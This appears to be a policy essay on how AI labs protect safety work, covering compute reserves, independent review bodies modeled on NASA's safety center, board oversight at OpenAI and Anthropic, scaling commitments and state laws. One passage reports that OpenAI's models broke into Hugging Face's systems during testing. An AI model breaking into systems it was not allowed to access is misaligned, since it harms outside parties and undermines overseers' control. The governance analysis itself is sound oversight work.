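The weak point of a minimum share of computing for safety work is deciding what counts as safety work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% to its computing costs. A lab that counts monitoring as safety work could therefore report a large share without running any alignment experiments. Alignment research, evaluation and monitoring need separate minimums. Policy research and product safety need a minimum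 number of staff instead.

A minimum can also become a maximum, since a manager who has handed over the required 5% has a good excuse for refusing more. Reserved chips may also sit idle while the rest of the lab is short of them. The safety teams could lend out the chips they don't need, as long as they decide when to lend and can take them back.

A failing compute reserve will probably look fine in the quarterly figures. Signs of failure include safety teams getting most of their hours in the last week of the quarter or on the oldest hardware, or a footnote that changes the definition of safety work. If researchers are still waiting for chips when the report shows a full reserve, the board should trust the researchers over the report.

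### Separate the checkers from the people they check

After NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended that the managers who had to meet the launch schedule no longer control technical requirements or waivers. They also recommended an independent safety organization with authority at every level.

NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center that same year. Bryan O'Connor, who had resigned from the shuttle program in 1996, was by then the agency's chief safety officer and helped organize it. The center is small and draws on specialists from universities, industry and all ten NASA field centers. When someone raises a technical concern, it assembles a team to investigate. According to *Purpose, Principles, and Challenges of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center*, its job includes taking alternative technical opinions to senior management.

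NASA funds the center from the agency as a whole, not from any single program. According to SpaceNews, NASA said this would free the center from bias about schedule and cost. Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) reports that the center could also stop a flight in its early days. The center handled 49 requests in its first six months, on a budget of $45 million. About three-quarters came independently from engineers, safety experts, senior managers and at least two anonymous tipsters. This is encouraging, because people don't usually bring problems to an office they think is powerless.

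The center has lasted. NASA's *A Look Back* counts more than 850 assessments in the center's first 15 years, or about 57 a year. Ralph Roe, who is not a neutral judge because he was its first director, told Federal News Network nearly 20 years after it opened that it had become ingrained in NASA's safety culture and that all the programs used it.

It is harder to show that the center made flying safer. The shuttle flew 22 more times before NASA retired it in 2011 and never lost another crew. But even if each flight still had a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about 64%.

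An AI lab could also use the center as a model for avoiding part of the argument over whether safety staff should sit with researchers. NASA kept program managers responsible for the safety of their own programs and went to the center for a second opinion. A lab could likewise leave its alignment researchers beside the people who train models, and set up a small group with its own budget to investigate when one of them objects. The group's head should report to the chief executive or the board, and no product or research manager should influence its members' pay.

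However, a chief executive who narrows the mission can also cut the budget of an independent group funded from the top. If that happened, the board would see investigations finish after the launch, or a year in which every request came from management rather than ordinary engineers. More anonymous tips and fewer signed ones would also be a bad sign.

Using outside evaluators is one way to protect safety work, because the lab doesn't control their careers. OpenAI's program of embedded assessors has procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods, but the lab still decides whether to invite the assessors back.

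### Put oversight above the executives

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some power over safety to people who don't run the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General also calls for a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but can attend all of the board's meetings.

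The committee has used these powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had also delayed other models, and that there had been no pushback. Chief executives usually make the release decisions at OpenAI, so this is a real check. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why.

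The committee may have less control over what happens before a release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, when there was no launch to halt. In late June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier problems. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff.

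That last problem looks fixable. The company has to give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), says it's hard for such directors not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits."

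Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two directors serve only the foundation. OpenAI appointed the second, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI probably would not have chosen him if it only wanted a committee for appearances. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behavior it can verify from outside, and it makes sense to judge his own committee the same way.

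Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on the other three, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Trust can therefore replace most of the board, but it has no general power to stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. They need approval from both the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are already just as dangerous.

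In April 2026 the Trust gained the right to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy. Even so, Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He adds that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. The agreement that set up the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check all the conditions.

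A single vacancy can change who controls a board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Trust had therefore lost its majority, with three directors on each side and the chief executive breaking ties.

Oversight that relies on firing people is also hard to use. OpenAI's board had to take Altman back days after firing him in 2023, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that they had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of AI safety. A board is much more likely to use a power to delay one model by two weeks. If its safety committee has no staff and no record of delays, or learns about incidents from the news, the committee probably can't delay a release in practice.

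### Publish commitments

A lab can also promise publicly what it will do if its models become dangerous, as Anthropic did in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place or pause once a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic believes the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with such weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

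On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models come out before such trials finish. It also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

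Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet. The argument is serious, but any lab could make it at any time, so it is a poor guide to when a lab should stop.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favorably. The old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, and gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. Williams and Freund prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. The company also kept its existing safeguards and now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling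 Policy v3*, is more critical and treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments.

A lab can weaken a commitment without narrowing its mission. Anthropic did so while its mission still called for responsible development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Its seven reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

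The Index also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's pauses later that summer. OpenAI cited a threshold in its own framework when it slowed down, so published commitments can still matter even after a company has loosened them.

Vague wording in safety policies is an early warning. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing. A policy that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger promises are evidently possible.

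A board can make safety promises harder to weaken by requiring a delay before any change takes effect. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which gives critics no guaranteed time to object. A lab could instead announce any weakening 90 days ahead, with its reasons and a recorded board vote.

### Rely on the law

The law now requires some safety work whatever a lab's mission says. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. TensorFeed lists other duties under the law, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

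New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will also require companies to publish frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

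An executive can't declare these duties out of scope, but the California law lets companies choose most of what they promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model. OpenAI disputes this. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. The fine is also small compared with what AI labs spend. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 million on computing power about every 13 minutes.

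A company can also respond by promising less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to comply with the California law and a European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework omits the commitment to stop development when a model reaches a critical level of capability. It also says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside testers, while the older one says OpenAI works with them. Comparing the two can show which promises OpenAI expects to keep under threat of a fine.

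| Kind of safety work | What the state laws require | What they leave to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | A published account of how the lab manages catastrophic risks, which can include losing control of a model | Whether anyone does the research |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Published frameworks and incident reports, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | The number of evaluators, the length of tests and most thresholds |
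| Product safety | Little, unless the harm is catastrophic | Nearly everything |
| Policy and societal research | Nothing | Everything |

Product safety has some legal support apart from a lab's mission. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, which gives executives a financial reason to keep the staff who protect vulnerable users. OpenAI also promised the California attorney general that it would keep reducing risks to teenagers.

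No regulator will notice if a lab's last labor economist leaves, so a board that wants labor economics research to continue has to name it in the scope rule and set aside money for salaries. OpenAI's foundation could instead hire the economists itself, because the company must give it reasonable access to its models and employees. It isn't clear whether those economists would get the data on how people use ChatGPT.
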